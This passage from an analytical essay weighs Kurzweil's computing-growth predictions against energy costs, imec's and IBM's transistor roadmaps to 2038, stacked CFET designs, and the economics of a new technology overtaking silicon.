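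The 200-fold figure depends on how much more energy a 16-bit operation is assumed to need than a 4-bit one. Ho and colleagues assume 16 times as much, because the size of a simple multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. On real GPUs, halving the number of bits usually only doubles the speed. If a 16-bit operation needed only four times as much energy as a 4-bit one, the remaining gain would be about 840-fold.

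Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. An H100 cost about 30,000 dollars in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years costs about 3,000 dollars at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. If energy efficiency also improved 200-fold and electricity prices stayed level, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computing. That is 11 doublings, which would take 19 years at a doubling time of 1.7 years.

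Kurzweil's target for 2023 is within this limit, but some of his later targets are not. The appendix gives around 2037 as the date when one cent will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, such a machine would use about 2 watts, so its electricity would cost more than the machine within two days. Kurzweil expects 1,000 dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2049. With 4-bit operations at the same efficiency, this computer would need 21 gigawatts, as much as about 20 of today's largest data-centre sites.

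These limits apply to chips that discard information. A NAND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, so the inputs are lost. A reversible computer would keep enough information to reconstruct its inputs and would recover most of the energy stored in its circuits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* notes that such computation has no known fundamental lower limit on its energy use. But losses approach zero only as the circuits run very slowly, so a reversible computer would need more hardware to reach the same speed.

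### Chip plans to 2038

Transistors will shrink very little over the next decade if the industry follows the plans of imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the major chipmakers. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, describes a roadmap in which density depends more than before on the size of cells, which are small groups of transistors that each perform one logical function. Generation names no longer refer to any physical length, since transistors in the "0.3-nanometre" generation would be 39 nanometres apart.

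A report by a Chinese technology news site, 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), lists the main steps:

| Generation | Expected | Distance between transistors | Cell height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A14 (1.4 nm) | 2028 | about 45 nm | not given here |
| A10 (1 nm) | around 2030 | about 42 nm | not given here |
| A5 (0.5 nm) | 2035–2036 | not given here | about 64 nm |
| A3 (0.3 nm) | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm |

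Reducing the distance from 45 to 39 nanometres fits only 15 percent more transistors into a row over ten years. The rest of the gain has to come from reducing the cell height, which falls by 22 percent from A5 to A3. If the distance falls from 42 to 39 nanometres in the same step, density rises about 1.4-fold in two to three years, whereas doubling every two years would raise it 2- to 2.8-fold.

According to Ho and colleagues, an older industry roadmap, from 2022, also projected a slow pace, with the distance falling from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

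Engineers plan to keep raising density by stacking transistors. Every logic circuit combines two types, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, places one on top of the other. In mid-2026 imec expected the first CFETs around 2033. By November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, expected commercial use only in 2036, 快科技 reports. The date moved three years in about five months, which shows that plans for even a single step are uncertain.

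IBM is more optimistic. In June 2026 it presented a stacked design called Nanostack, which it expects to allow at least another decade of progress (Chen, 2026, *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*). IBM says production could begin within five years at the earliest. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has shown a CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors. No company has announced a schedule for mass production.

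Manufacturers can also stack whole blocks of circuits. Huawei did so in a phone processor in 2026 and reported a 53.5 percent increase in density. TechNews' *imec 公布製程藍圖* (2026) describes imec's plans for similar gains from the design of the whole system, such as its power supply and cooling. Stacking raises the number of transistors per unit of area, but each layer adds manufacturing steps and heat, so density can improve faster than the number of transistors per dollar or per watt.

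### Can new technologies take over?

Kurzweil's answer to such limits is that a new technology takes over when the old one stalls. A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose that a new technology costs R times as much as the old one, and that their costs fall at instantaneous yearly rates a and b. The new one becomes cheaper after

years = ln R / (a − b)

In an example from Farmer and Lafond, solar panels that get 10 percent cheaper each year take ln 3 / 0.1, or about 11 years, to overtake a competitor that starts at a third of their price and never gets cheaper.

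For chips, suppose the new technology costs ten times as much and improves at a = 0.5. If the old chips still improve at b = 0.4, the new technology takes 23 years to overtake them, and few investors will wait that long. If b drops to 0.1, it takes less than six years. A slowdown in the old chips therefore makes it much easier for a successor to take over and gives investors a better reason to fund its development.

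But the calculation also implies a slowdown. During those six years, buyers still use the old technology, and their costs fall only 1.8-fold instead of tenfold, as they would have at the earlier pace. The trend stays smooth only if a successor is nearly competitive when the slowdown begins. The formula also applies only if a fast-improving successor exists.

Computing has successfully moved to new technologies several times. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, FinFETs solved much of the leakage problem, and GPUs kept improving quickly after progress in ordinary processors slowed. GPUs had already been on sale for years as graphics chips, so buyers did not have to wait for a new industry to develop.

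Improvement in clock speeds, memory and disks also slowed, and no successor restored the old pace. Charts of successive paradigms show the technologies that succeeded, so they seldom include these cases. GPUs took over much of the work but have not brought the faster doubling that Kurzweil's curve requires.

Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional circuits would be the next technology by 2019, which allows a fairer test. He was right about the direction, since manufacturers now stack memory chips and have begun to stack logic. But if imec's latest date holds, manufacturers will not stack individual transistors until 17 years after his 2019 date.

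Some candidates would replace silicon. In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML reported making transistors from two-dimensional materials, which are only a few atoms thick. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that they used standard production tools and full-size wafers, and that 94 percent of the transistors worked. This is an advance over laboratory samples made one at a time, but a chip needs nearly all of its transistors to work. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. At a 94 percent success rate, even a circuit of 100 transistors would have only a 0.2 percent chance of having no defects, assuming failures are independent.
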